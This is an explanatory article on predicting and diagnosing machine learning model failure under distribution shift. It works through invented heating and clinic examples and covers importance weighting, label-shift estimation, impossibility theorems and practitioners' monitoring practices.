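# Using knowledge of the data-generating process to predict when and why a machine learning model fails

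## Data-generating processes and model failure

A data-generating process is the set of real-world causes, choices and chance events that produce observed data. A machine learning model is a program that learns from past cases to predict an outcome from a set of inputs, and the process behind its data covers everything that produces those inputs and outcomes. For a lender's model, that includes how people earn and spend, which of them apply for a loan, and who later repays. In training, the model learns regularities that the process produced in past data. After deployment, it applies them to new cases, but the process may have changed by then. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the data a model was trained on and that of the data it is now used on. Someone who understands the process may be able to predict which shifts would make the model less accurate, and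 to work out afterwards which one did.

### Origin of the term

The term "data-generating process" comes from statistics and econometrics. Since Ronald Fisher's work in the 1920s, statisticians have treated a data set as a sample from a probability model, and the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo brought a probability approach into econometrics. *Avoiding Malpractice in Econometrics* (2025) traces David Hendry's methodology to Haavelmo. Hendry, a British econometrician, made the data-generating process a central concept. In *General-to-Specific Modeling*, Campos, Ericsson and Hendry define the process as an unknown, high-dimensional probability distribution from which the data come, and they count the procedures for measuring and collecting the data as part of it.

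For a whole economy, that distribution would involve millions of variables and far too many parameters to estimate. Econometricians therefore work with a "local" data-generating process, the probability mechanism for only the variables under study. They derive it by dropping all other variables, and each omission can lose information or leave a relationship that does not stay constant. A model can at best capture the main features of its local process, and a change in something the modeller left out can still make the model fail.

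### Mechanisms and causal graphs

Take a group of houses on winter mornings. Altitude affects whether the morning is freezing, and the temperature affects whether the household has the heating on. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, so here it is

altitude → temperature → heating

Write A, T and H for the three variables. Their joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values, and the rules of probability always allow one to write it as P(A) × P(T | A) × P(H | A, T), where the bar means "given". The graph allows a simplification. No arrow runs directly from altitude to heating, so for anyone who knows the temperature, the altitude adds nothing:

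P(A, T, H) = P(A) × P(T | A) × P(H | T)

Each factor is a conditional distribution that describes a mechanism, meaning how a single variable depends on its direct causes. For a variable with no causes in the graph, such as altitude, the factor is the variable's own distribution. With any number of variables, the joint distribution is the product of these factors, one per variable, provided the arrows never form a loop.

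The example below uses invented numbers. A fifth of the houses are at high elevation. These houses have freezing weather on 70% of mornings and the lower ones on 20%, or 30% overall. Households heat their homes on 90% of freezing mornings and 20% of mild ones.

*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) uses altitude (A) and temperature (T) to explain why the causal order of the factors matters. The physics that makes high places cold is much the same in every country, so P(T | A) carries over to a country with more mountains. The joint distribution can also be written as P(T) × P(A | T), but those factors are not stable in the same way. Suppose nine tenths of the houses are now at high altitude. Only P(A) changes in the causal version, while both factors change in the reversed one. The share of freezing mornings rises from 30% to 65%, and the probability that a house with a freezing morning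 is at high altitude rises from 47% to 97%.

The example is based on two general claims. The first, the principle of independent causal mechanisms, is that a system consists of modules that do not inform or influence each other. The second, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, is that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of the causal factors. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) also makes both claims, and points out that variables can depend strongly on one another even when the mechanisms are independent. Sparsity is a hypothesis about how the world usually changes, and a recession or an epidemic could plausibly alter many mechanisms at once.

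### Loss and failure

Suppose an energy supplier uses a very simple model: it predicts that the heating is on if the thermometer reads 0 °C or below, and off otherwise. To judge a model one needs a loss, a number that measures how bad a single prediction was. Here the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The expected loss, or risk, is the average over the whole distribution:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

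where f is the model, X the inputs, Y the true outcome and ℓ the loss. The supplier's model is wrong on 10% of freezing mornings and 20% of mild ones, so its expected loss is 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.17.

A model fails, in the sense used from here on, when its expected loss rises above its earlier level by more than a stated tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, write the condition as

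R_now(f) > R_reference(f) + ε

With a tolerance ε of 0.05, the supplier's model fails once its expected loss exceeds 0.22. One can instead make the tolerance a proportion of the original loss, or set a fixed floor such as 80% accuracy.

Whether a model counts as having failed also depends on the period over which its loss is averaged. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares the threshold with the average expected loss over all time steps since monitoring began. If the supplier's expected loss stood at 0.17 for 90 days and then jumped to 0.38, that running average would not cross the threshold of 0.22 until the 29th day at the higher loss, although the model would have failed immediately if each day were judged separately.

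By this definition, a distribution shift is not itself a failure. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) stress in *Why did the Model Fail?* that many shifts have no effect on a particular model and that some improve its performance. The move to higher ground improves this model's performance. With 65% of mornings freezing, its expected loss falls from 0.17 to 0.65 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.135, because it does better on freezing mornings. The distribution of its input has changed a great deal, but the model needs no repair. Altitude, which caused the shift, is not one of the model's inputs.

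### Four kinds of change

**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the probability of each outcome given the inputs, P(Y | X), stays the same. The move to higher ground is an example. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption when the inputs cause the outcome. It can still greatly reduce a model's accuracy when the new inputs look unlike anything in the training data, as in the book's example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons.

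**Label shift** is a change in the frequency of outcomes, P(Y), while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(X | Y), stays the same. It suits problems where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. In flu season more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms. Podkopaev and Ramdas doubt that P(X | Y) stays fixed in real cases, since mutations and partly effective vaccines can change the symptoms too. They also simulate a harmless label shift, in which the share of one class falls from 70% to 30% while the two classes remain well separated. A rule that splits the classes at the midpoint between them misclassifies about 2.3% of each, so its expected loss is the same for any mix.

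**Concept shift** is a change in the chance of an outcome given the inputs, P(Y | X). *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a common example from lending, a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy, after which an applicant with the same income and history carries a different risk of default. Among the houses, concept shift would occur if more people worked from home and heated on 40% of mild mornings instead of 20%. The supplier's expected loss would then be 0.31.

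**Recording change** is a change in how people or machines measure, code or process the world into data. The world itself may not have changed. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguish the true features X from the recorded features X*, and treat the step between them, P(X* | X), as a separate mechanism. Their example is a music streaming service whose software fails to match some users to their listening events and fills in zeros. These users appear inactive in the data, although they listen as much as before.

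A similar fault could affect the supplier. If half of the temperature readings went missing at random and the software replaced each missing value with 0 °C, the model would treat half of the mild mornings as freezing and be wrong on 80% of those.

| What changed | Mornings recorded as freezing | Expected loss | Above 0.22? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 0.17 | No |
| More houses high up (covariate shift) | 65% | 0.135 | No |
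| More heating on mild mornings (concept shift) | 30% | 0.31 | Yes |
| Half the readings replaced by 0 °C (recording change) | 65% | 0.38 | Yes |

The recording fault and the move uphill produce the same share of freezing readings, so data without outcomes may not be enough to tell which change occurred. The fault also resembles concept shift, because households now heat on only 52% of the mornings *recorded* as freezing, down from 90%, although no household has changed its habits. The distinction matters because retraining is a reasonable response to new habits, but a broken feed needs to be repaired.

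Papers define these types of shift differently. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses "concept shift" only for cases where either the input distribution P(X) or the outcome distribution P(Y) stays fixed, and groups the remaining shifts as "other". *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses the term for cases where both P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) change.

Some overlap between types of shift is unavoidable, because label shift normally changes P(Y | X) too. Suppose 90% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. If the share of patients with flu rises from 5% to 20%, the chance that a feverish patient has flu rises from 32% to 69%, even though flu causes fever as often as before. It is clearest to name the shift after the mechanism that changed, here the frequency of flu, but this requires knowing whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

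### Reference data and label delay

Judging whether a model has become worse requires reference data, which are labelled data (inputs with their true outcomes) from a period when the model's performance was known. They may be test data that the developers set aside before deployment or records from an earlier month in which the model did acceptably well. In the heating example, the baseline of 0.17 comes from the reference data.

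The current figure is harder to obtain because some labels never arrive and others are subject to label delay, the time between a prediction and when its true outcome becomes known. Leest and colleagues give three examples of this delay. A lender learns of a default only months after deciding to lend. A streaming service can count a customer as lost, or churned, only after a period of inactivity. Confirming fraud may require a manual investigation, a customer's report or a later chargeback, in which the bank reverses a payment.

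In the meantime, engineers mainly monitor the distribution of the inputs and counts of missing or malformed values. According to Leest and colleagues, these proxies correlate only weakly with actual losses in performance. The concept shift in the table above may help explain why, since it nearly doubled the expected loss but left the recorded temperatures unchanged.

### The argument in five premises

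Knowledge of the process could make up for some of what the missing labels would have provided. The case for thinking that it lets people predict and explain failure rests on five premises:

1. The process splits into mechanisms that can change separately.
2. People know what those mechanisms are.
3. The data show which mechanism changed.
4. People can compute the effect of that change on the model's errors.
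5. The process keeps the same parts.

If all five premises hold, people can predict and explain failure. To predict it, an engineer chooses a change that seems possible, replaces the old factor in the product with the new one, and recomputes the expected loss. The prediction applies only if that change occurs. To explain a failure, the engineer traces a rise in loss back to the factor that changed. This took one line of arithmetic in the house example because the example was built to satisfy every premise.

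Researchers who build methods of this kind have to assume many of the premises listed. Zhang, Singh and colleagues developed a method that divides a change in performance among the mechanisms behind it. They assume that shifts come from independent changes in one or more factors, which is close to the first premise, and that the causal graph is known and every variable is observed, which is a strong version of the second.

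The method also assumes that any value a mechanism now produces was possible under the reference distribution, which bears on the fourth premise. It reweights old cases to imitate new conditions, and reweighting cannot supply a case that never occurred. If the supplier's records contain no morning below −10 °C, they cannot show how households heat their homes on such a morning.

The fifth premise is that the list of factors in the product is still the right one. It is easy to overlook because it is built into the notation, where replacing a factor leaves the rest of the list unchanged. A real process may gain or lose parts, as it would if the town connected every house to a central heating plant.

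The third premise matters more after deployment than before it. Before deployment, an engineer who asks how a colder district would affect the model has chosen the change herself, so she does not need to detect it. After deployment, she needs the third premise when the loss has risen and the recorded temperatures are consistent with both a colder district and a broken thermometer.

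## What unlabelled inputs can reveal about a model's errors

Until labels arrive, an engineer has only the reference data and the new inputs. These are enough to work out the model's current error rate only if that rate is identifiable, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions together leave only one value it could have. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces sampling error, but it will not determine a rate that is not identifiable.

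### Three explanations for one change

Take another invented example. A clinic tests people for a condition that 10% of them have. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 10% of those who do not, and the model simply predicts "condition" whenever the test is positive. It misses a fifth of the people with the condition and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest, so its error rate is

0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11

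At this stage 17% of tests are positive, with 8% being true positives and 9% false positives. Some months later 31% are positive, and nobody yet knows which of the new patients have the condition.

There may have been an outbreak, so that more people have the condition but the test works as before. This would be a label shift. If a share q of people have the condition, the share of positive tests is 0.80q + 0.10(1 − q), which equals 0.31 when q is 0.30. The error rate would then be 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.13.

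Alternatively, other clinics may have started to refer patients because they tested positive. In that case, the proportion of positive results has changed but the probability of having the condition given a particular result has not, so this is a covariate shift. In the reference data, 47% of people with a positive test have the condition (0.08 / 0.17), as do 2.4% of those with a negative test (0.02 / 0.83). The model is therefore wrong about 53% of the positives and 2.4% of the negatives, and its error rate is 0.31 × 0.53 + 0.69 × 0.024, or about 0.18.

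A third possibility is a faulty batch of test kits that reacts to something harmless. The condition is as common as before and the test still catches 80% of cases, so correct positives still make up 8% of all tests. The remaining positives, 23% of all tests, are false alarms, so the test now flags about 26% of healthy people (0.23 / 0.90). Missed cases make up another 2% of all tests, which brings the error rate to 0.25.

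| Explanation | People with the condition | Positives who have it | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10% | 47% | 11% |
| Outbreak (label shift) | 30% | 77% | 13% |
| Referrals (covariate shift) | 16% | 47% | 18% |
| Faulty kits (recording change) | 10% | 26% | 25% |

The clinic sees only that 31% of tests are positive, and all three explanations fit that equally well. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the model has failed if the cause was referrals or faulty kits, but not if it was an outbreak.

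If any change is possible, the error rate could be anything from 0% (everyone with a positive test has the condition and nobody else does) to 100% (the reverse). Partial knowledge narrows the range. Suppose a separate survey shows that 10% of the clinic's patients still have the condition. The model flags 31% of all patients, so at least 21% of patients are false alarms. At worst, all 31% are false alarms and the model also misses the 10% who are ill, giving an error rate of 41%. The clinic would then know that the model had failed, but not why.

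### The general result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this problem is general. An engineer who knows the full reference distribution and the full distribution of the new inputs can identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if those distributions and the assumptions about the shift allow only one P(Y | X) for the new data.

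One half of the proof is that if only one P(Y | X) is possible, the engineer can combine it with the known distribution of inputs to compute any classifier's error.

For the other half, suppose that two versions of P(Y | X), A and B, both fit everything the engineer knows but differ for some inputs. The engineer can build a classifier that predicts 0 wherever A gives outcome 1 a higher chance than B does, and 1 wherever A gives it a lower chance. Wherever A and B differ, this classifier is wrong more often if A is true. It therefore has two possible error rates, and the engineer can't tell from the data which is correct. In the clinic, both positives and negatives are more likely to have the condition after an outbreak than after a change in referrals, so this classifier never predicts the condition. It would be wrong 30% of the time in an outbreak and 16% of the time after the change in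 referrals.

The proposition is about an arbitrary classifier, and its proof chooses one based on where two versions of P(Y | X) disagree. A particular model can have the same error under both versions. For example, the clinic's model would also have an error rate of 13% if 58% of the positives and none of the negatives had the condition. The proposition therefore implies that a method that works for any model has to assume enough to determine P(Y | X), but not that every model's accuracy is unknowable after every shift.

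It follows that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. A method that is right for referrals must give 18% in the clinic, and one that is right for outbreaks must give 13% from the same data. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, whose proportions change. They state that covariate shift and label shift then imply different error rates for every classifier, which seems too strong. If the two classes were equally common in the reference data and the classifier splits them at the midpoint, both assumptions give the same error rate. The conclusion still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the error rates differ.

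### Weighting old cases to match new inputs

The two standard ways around this result each assume that one part of the data-generating process has stayed fixed. Under covariate shift, P(Y | X) is assumed fixed, and the method is importance weighting, which gives more weight to reference cases whose inputs have become more common and less to those whose inputs have become rarer.

Chow (2022), in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, derives it by rewriting the expected loss. The average loss over the new distribution equals the average over the reference distribution if each case has the weight P_new(x, y) / P_ref(x, y). Both probabilities split into an input part and an outcome part, P(x) × P(y | x). Covariate shift makes the outcome parts equal, so they cancel:

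R_new(f) = E_ref[w(X) × ℓ(f(X), Y)], with w(x) = P_new(x) / P_ref(x)

The remaining ratio involves only inputs, so estimating it doesn't require the new labels. In the clinic, positive tests rose from 17% to 31% of the total, so they get a weight of 31/17, or 1.82. Negative tests fell from 83% to 69%, so they get a weight of 69/83, or 0.83. Among 1,000 reference patients, the model was wrong about 90 with positive tests and 20 with negative ones. The weighted count is 90 × 1.82 + 20 × 0.83, or about 181 errors per 1,000, which is the 18% found above.

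Weighting cannot make up for inputs missing from the reference data, such as the energy supplier's cold mornings. The reference inputs must cover the new ones, a condition called overlapping support. If 5% of the new tests come back "inconclusive" and no reference test did, calculating the weight for that result would require dividing by zero, and the overall error rate is uncertain by up to five percentage points.

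Weak overlap also makes the estimated error rate unstable. Suppose that 2 of 2,000 reference patients had a result that 10% of patients now have. Each of those two gets a weight of 100, and each one the model got wrong adds five points to the estimated error rate. Chow describes one remedy, shrinking the large weights, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias.

An engineer can find the weights for a test with two results by counting. With photographs or long medical records, hardly any input occurs twice, so the engineer must estimate the density of old and new cases around each input. Chow warns that such direct estimates do badly when there are many variables. Other methods avoid estimating densities and choose weights that make the old inputs resemble the new ones on average.

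Reference labels can also be selective. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lent them money, so its labelled cases are not a representative sample even of its past applicants. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) gives assumptions under which a model's error on a new population is still identifiable when covariate shift and selective labels occur together. It claims to be the first to handle both.

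### Recovering how common each outcome is

Under label shift, P(X | Y) stays fixed. In the clinic, this means that the distribution of test results hasn't changed among people with the condition or among people without it. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses this to estimate the new outcome frequencies from the model's own predictions.

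The engineer starts with the reference data and measures how often the model makes each prediction for each true outcome. These rates form the confusion matrix, and for the clinic they are 80% and 20% for people with the condition, and 10% and 90% for people without it. A prediction depends on the outcome only through the inputs, so if P(X | Y) has not changed, neither have these rates. The share of each prediction in the new data is then an average of known rates, weighted by the unknown outcome frequencies:

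0.31 = 0.80 × q + 0.10 × (1 − q)

q = (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30

With more outcomes, each possible prediction has its own equation, and the engineer solves them together by inverting the matrix. The same numbers give the error rate. The model misses a fifth of the 30% of people who have the condition and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 70%, so it is wrong for 13% of people overall. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) applies this error-rate formula separately within groups of people, for cases where an outcome has become more common in some groups than in others, and then averages the results, weighted by group size.

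The model does not have to be accurate for this to work. Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that flags 0.1% of chest X-rays in its first months and 5% in January. They suspect that the true rate in January is above 5%, because the model learned when pneumonia was rare. To use invented rates, if the detector catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 0.02% of other patients, it flags 0.1% of patients when 0.1% have pneumonia. At the same rates, flagging 5% in January implies that (0.05 − 0.0002) / (0.80 − 0.0002), or 6.2%, of patients have it. After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the estimator in 1966.

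Besides label shift, the method requires that every outcome that occurs now also occurred in the reference data, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. With two outcomes, invertible means that the model flags people with the condition at a different rate from people without it. If it flagged 10% of both groups, the share of people flagged would stay at 10% however far the condition spread.

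A model that barely separates the groups is nearly as bad. If its rates of positives in the two groups are 80% and 10%, a sampling error of one point in the overall share of positives moves the estimated frequency of the condition by 1.4 points. With rates of 12% and 10%, the same error moves the estimate by 50 points. The error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove similarly loosens as the matrix gets closer to being non-invertible, and it tightens as the samples grow.

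New inputs can sometimes show that the label shift assumption is false. In the clinic, label shift would put the share of positive tests between 10% (nobody has the condition) and 80% (everybody has it), so a share of 85% would rule it out. A share of 31% would be consistent with label shift even if the real cause was the faulty kits. In that case, the method would estimate that 30% of people had the condition and that the model was wrong 13% of the time, when the true figures were 10% and 25%. Covariate shift is even harder to refute, because any mix of inputs is compatible with it as long as the supports overlap.

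### Looser assumptions

*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (Lang and Liu, 2025) relaxes the label shift assumption to cover changes in symptoms like those seen after Covid-19. It allows P(X | Y) to change, as long as the probability of each set of symptoms changes by the same factor for every disease. If a cough with fever becomes twice as common among flu patients, it must also become twice as common among everyone else. Lang and Liu prove that, under some further conditions, the new distribution is still identifiable without new labels. The faulty test kits would break the same-factor assumption because they changed only healthy people's results.

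An engineer can also let the inputs and their relationship to the outcome change together, as long as the change follows a formula with a few unknown coefficients. The engineer then looks for coefficients that reproduce the distribution of the new inputs. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, shows that even a perfect match may not reveal the right coefficients, because different coefficients can produce the same distribution of inputs. Choi distinguishes this from weak identification, where the distributions differ, but too little to tell apart in a sample of realistic size.

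Choi tested the approach on prediction sets, sets of plausible outcomes built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In a simulation where the formula was right and the inputs carried enough information, using the estimated shift to adjust the predictions as well as the weights made the sets about 30% shorter, and they still contained the true outcome at almost the intended rate. In other simulations the adjusted sets missed the true outcome far too often, and real data showed no consistent benefit. Deciding in advance whether to make the adjustment, without new labels, remains an open problem.

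### Impossibility theorems

Results of this kind go back to work on domain adaptation, which means building a model for new conditions from labelled old data and unlabelled new data. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, showed that importance weighting can fix a failing model in one task and make a working model fail in another, even when the available data are the same in both.

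In a version of their example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the reference cases are spread evenly. The outcome is 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The model must use a single cut-off, predicting 1 below it and 0 above it. The new inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Without weighting, the best cut-off is 0.7, so the model predicts 0 for every new case. With weighting, only reference cases between 0.9 and 1 count, so the model predicts 1 for every new case. Weighting therefore cuts the error from 100% to 0% if the outcomes in that range are still 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they have changed to 0.

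The second task breaks covariate shift, but weighting can also fail when covariate shift holds. Ben-David and colleagues show that covariate shift is a weaker assumption than it looks. For example, the reference inputs might fall only on odd-numbered points along a line, all with outcome 0, and the new inputs only on even-numbered points, all with outcome 1. No input appears in both sets, so no input's outcome has changed and covariate shift holds. The points can be arbitrarily close together, which makes the two sets of inputs look almost the same. Yet a cut-off model that fits the reference data is wrong about nearly every new input. Giving the missing points a tiny probability would technically make the supports overlap, but it would not help in practice.

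Their theorems generalise this. Suppose covariate shift holds and the old and new inputs are similar. For any learning method and any sample sizes, there is a task on which the method has at least an even chance of producing a model that is wrong at least half the time. The proof labels the new points in two opposite ways that both agree with the old data. Any model's error rates under the two labellings add up to 100%, so one of them is at least 50%. The same result holds if, instead of similar inputs, we assume that some simple model does well on both old and new data. Learning can succeed if the inputs are similar and such a model exists, and the covariate shift assumption is then unnecessary.

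*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about prediction sets that must contain the true class at the chosen rate within every class, so that good results on common classes cannot hide failures on rare ones. Returning every class each time would meet this requirement but would be useless.

They construct two worlds with the same reference data and the same new inputs. In one, a certain class occurs only on inputs where the model scores it as plausible. In the other, it also occurs where the model scores it as implausible. Nobody can tell which world is real without new labels, so a method that is reliable in both must include the class in its prediction sets even where the model scores it as implausible. In the first world, this makes the sets larger than necessary. More unlabelled inputs do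 not reduce this excess, but labels do. With 60 classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence, their procedure needs at least 74 new labels per class, or 4,440 in all, before it can exclude anything from every class.

### Are the worst cases realistic?

One objection is that these theorems allow the world to change in any way, while real changes are rarely so unfavourable. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (*Beyond Discrepancy*, 2024) observe that many models seem to cope with new conditions far better than worst-case theory would suggest. Ben-David and colleagues themselves accept that domain adaptation works in practice. There is some evidence for this objection. Garg and colleagues estimated accuracy from models' own confidence, and their estimates were usually within six percentage points of the true accuracy on standard image and text benchmarks, though much further off when new kinds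 of example appeared.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues set aside the worst case and assume that at least one of the engineer's candidate ways of describing the inputs makes old and new cases comparable. Suppose there are two candidate measurements and only one works in both places. If the other predicts badly in the old data, the old data are enough to reject it. If both predict well there, but the new values of one lie far from any old value, unlabelled inputs are enough to reject that one. If both still look equally good, the engineer needs some new labels, though perhaps only a few. This is more hopeful than the worst case, but the assumption would itself need support from knowledge of the process. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner also find settings in which unlabelled data provably help, although the samples may have to be very large.

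Tests on real shifts suggest that the failures also occur outside contrived cases. Han and colleagues took models that recognise human actions from body movements and used old data to set a separate threshold for each class, aiming for 90% reliability in every class. When the people being filmed changed, reliability in the worst tenth of classes averaged 81%. On a different data set recorded with other sensors, it was close to zero. The tests cover only a few benchmarks, so they do not show how often such shifts occur in deployment.

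The clinic example suggests another reply, since none of its three possible causes is perverse, yet the model's error rate is 13% after an outbreak, 18% after a change in referrals and 25% after a faulty batch of kits. The objection does count against the idea that an engineer must take every conceivable shift seriously. If she knows enough about the process to narrow the possibilities to these three, she can use a few labels to tell which one happened. Among 50 randomly chosen people with positive tests, doctors would expect to find the condition in about 39 after an outbreak, 24 after a change in referrals and 13 after a faulty batch. These numbers would typically vary by three or four through chance, so 50 examinations would usually be enough. If the kits might also be missing more real cases than before, the doctors would have to examine some people with negative tests as well.

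## Where knowledge of the process comes from

At the clinic, 50 examinations were enough to find the cause because the engineer had already narrowed the possibilities to three. To make that list, someone had to know that other clinics refer patients and that test kits come in batches. The argument's second premise, that people know the mechanisms, depends on how they learn about them. They can ask experts, analyse the data, consult the software that processes it, or keep a record of outside events.

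### Experts who draw the graph

The most direct way to get a causal graph is to ask people who work with the process. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at an online shop might do this for a model that predicts churn. The team proposes that a customer's age affects both how active she is and how likely she is to leave, and that customers who are likely to leave become less active. It also writes down limits on valid data, such as a maximum of 168 hours of activity a week, and notes that a competitor plans to advertise more next quarter.

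The arrow from churn to activity is debatable, and two experts who disagree about it can reach different conclusions from the same data. If people leave because they have stopped using the shop, a fall in activity is a covariate shift, and weighting old cases by activity gives the right error rate. If they stop using the shop because they have decided to leave, a wave of departures is closer to a label shift, and the same weighting will usually give the wrong error rate.

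Experts' knowledge may also never reach the people who build the model. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Avoid ML Failures by Asking the Right Questions* attributes repeated project failures to data science teams that missed or misunderstood a simple piece of business context. Their business colleagues often did not know what would be useful to mention. These claims are based on the experience of a few practitioners and researchers rather than a count of failures.

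### What data can reveal about the graph

Causal discovery means inferring a causal graph from data. A common approach looks for variables that are independent once the value of a third is known. In the earlier example, houses at high elevation run their heating on 69% of mornings and lower ones on 34%, so elevation and heating are related. But on freezing mornings the figure is 90% at both elevations, and on mild mornings it is 20% at both. An algorithm can infer from this that elevation and heating have no direct connection and that temperature links them.

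That still leaves three possible graphs:

altitude → temperature → heating

altitude ← temperature → heating

altitude ← temperature ← heating

All three graphs imply the same independence, and each can reproduce the joint distribution exactly, so more data would not distinguish them. The data do rule out altitude → temperature ← heating, because that graph would make altitude and heating unrelated overall. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, and the data narrow these to three if we assume that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones and that the independence isn't caused by several effects happening to cancel out.

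Picking the wrong graph leads to wrong predictions. Suppose a fuel subsidy raises the share of mornings with the heating on from 41% to 60%, and all the extra heating happens on mild mornings. The energy supplier's model, which predicts heating from temperature, is then wrong 36% of the time. An engineer who believed the third graph would treat heating as the cause and hold P(temperature | heating) fixed. She would predict an error rate of 23% and expect the subsidy to raise the share of freezing mornings from 30% to 42%.

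Causal order is less obvious in customer data than in the weather. In the online shop's graph, every pair of variables is directly connected, so the data contain no independence that could rule out any of the six possible causal orders of age, activity and churn. Common sense rules out the four in which age does not come first, because nothing a customer does will change her age. The remaining two differ only in the direction of the arrow between activity and churn, which the experts might disagree about. A price rise that made customers both less active and more likely to leave could also produce the same pattern with no arrow between activity and churn.

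An experiment can settle the direction. If the shop sends reminders to a random half of its customers, and those customers become more active but leave just as often, activity probably has little effect on churn. Data from several places can also help, because the factors of the true graph tend to be more stable across places than those of a reversed one, as with altitude and temperature. But this inference assumes that few mechanisms changed between the places, and whether that is true was one of the things the engineer hoped to learn from the graph.

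### Records that the software keeps

A chain of software turns events in the world into a model's inputs, and the causal graph for this part of the process is easier to get because people wrote the code. Data lineage is the record of which source tables and transformations produced each input. Tools such as dbt, which manages data transformations, derive it automatically as a graph. Instrumentation adds measurements at each step, such as whether a lookup succeeded, how old a table was, or which version of the code ran.

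*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Participants in only two sessions had lineage graphs for tracing faults. One of these teams used its graph to see where the number of samples dropped and quickly found the filter responsible. A team without a lineage graph spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change in its source data.

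Lineage shows which routes a fault could have taken, but someone still has to check whether it took them. One team recorded every version of its configuration but did not automatically compare configuration changes with changes in the data. The information needed for a diagnosis was recorded, but not in the same place as the alert.

### Outside events and what engineers look at

Engineers can't explain a change that began outside the company from software records. In an example from the survey by Leest and colleagues, page visits by younger users suddenly drop. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors, the engineer can wait. If a competitor's flash sale has changed how younger users behave, the engineer needs to retrain the model. If the cause is a changed table format combined with out-of-date data, the engineer needs to repair the fault.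 The engineer can't tell these causes apart from the drop in visits, but can by checking the marketing calendar, news of competitors and the pipeline's error logs.

The survey covers 94 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2009 and 2024, that use information beyond a model's inputs, predictions and labels. Seven use causal relations in the domain, and another seven use dependencies between steps of the software. Ten use measurements of outside conditions such as the weather, and six use written descriptions of events that might occur. So causal graphs are uncommon even in studies selected because they use context.

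They were even rarer in the focus groups, where no participant used one in production. When a model fails, engineers mostly start by looking at its outputs. Teams in six of the seven sessions tracked the distribution of predictions, and teams in five tracked statistics on the inputs at prediction time, such as the share of missing values. Data faults were the most common kind of failure participants described.

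The next step is often to split the figures by country, type of customer or product. A public holiday might affect sales in a single country. In one incident, however, every group changed, with false positives rising in some and false negatives in others. The team therefore suspected an internal fault, and the cause turned out to be an outage in an upstream system.

Teams relied on analysts happening to notice outside events. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one practitioner said. Another described how a temporary event had entered the training data. The retrained model adapted to it, and performance fell when the pattern disappeared. Seven sessions are too few to establish how common these practices are, and the researchers relied on participants' descriptions of their work without observing it. Still, the results suggest that many companies have the relevant knowledge but don't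 record it in a form a monitoring system could use.

### A hospital replaces its records system

Knowledge of how people record data can matter as much as knowledge of the world. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center replaced the CareVue records system in its intensive care units with MetaVision, and every measurement got a new code. The code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045, so a model trained on code 211 would receive no heart rate for any later patient.

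Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured the loss in performance on 21,877 intensive care stays. Their models used the first 24 hours of data to predict whether a patient would die in intensive care. They judged the models by AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to a randomly chosen patient who survives. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With the raw codes, the AUROC of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, fell by 0.29.

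Clinical experts then sorted the 181 codes into 68 concepts, so that both heart rate codes counted as heart rate. With these groups as inputs, the drop was only 0.06. Retraining every year on all earlier data did not quickly restore most of the models, and software that grouped codes by their written descriptions helped some types of model but not the random forest. Knowing which codes meant the same thing was enough for the experts to prevent most of the drop, without a causal graph of critical illness.

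Researchers missed the problem in earlier studies of these records because the public version hides the dates of care. They therefore mixed records from all years at random, so their models trained on both sets of codes.

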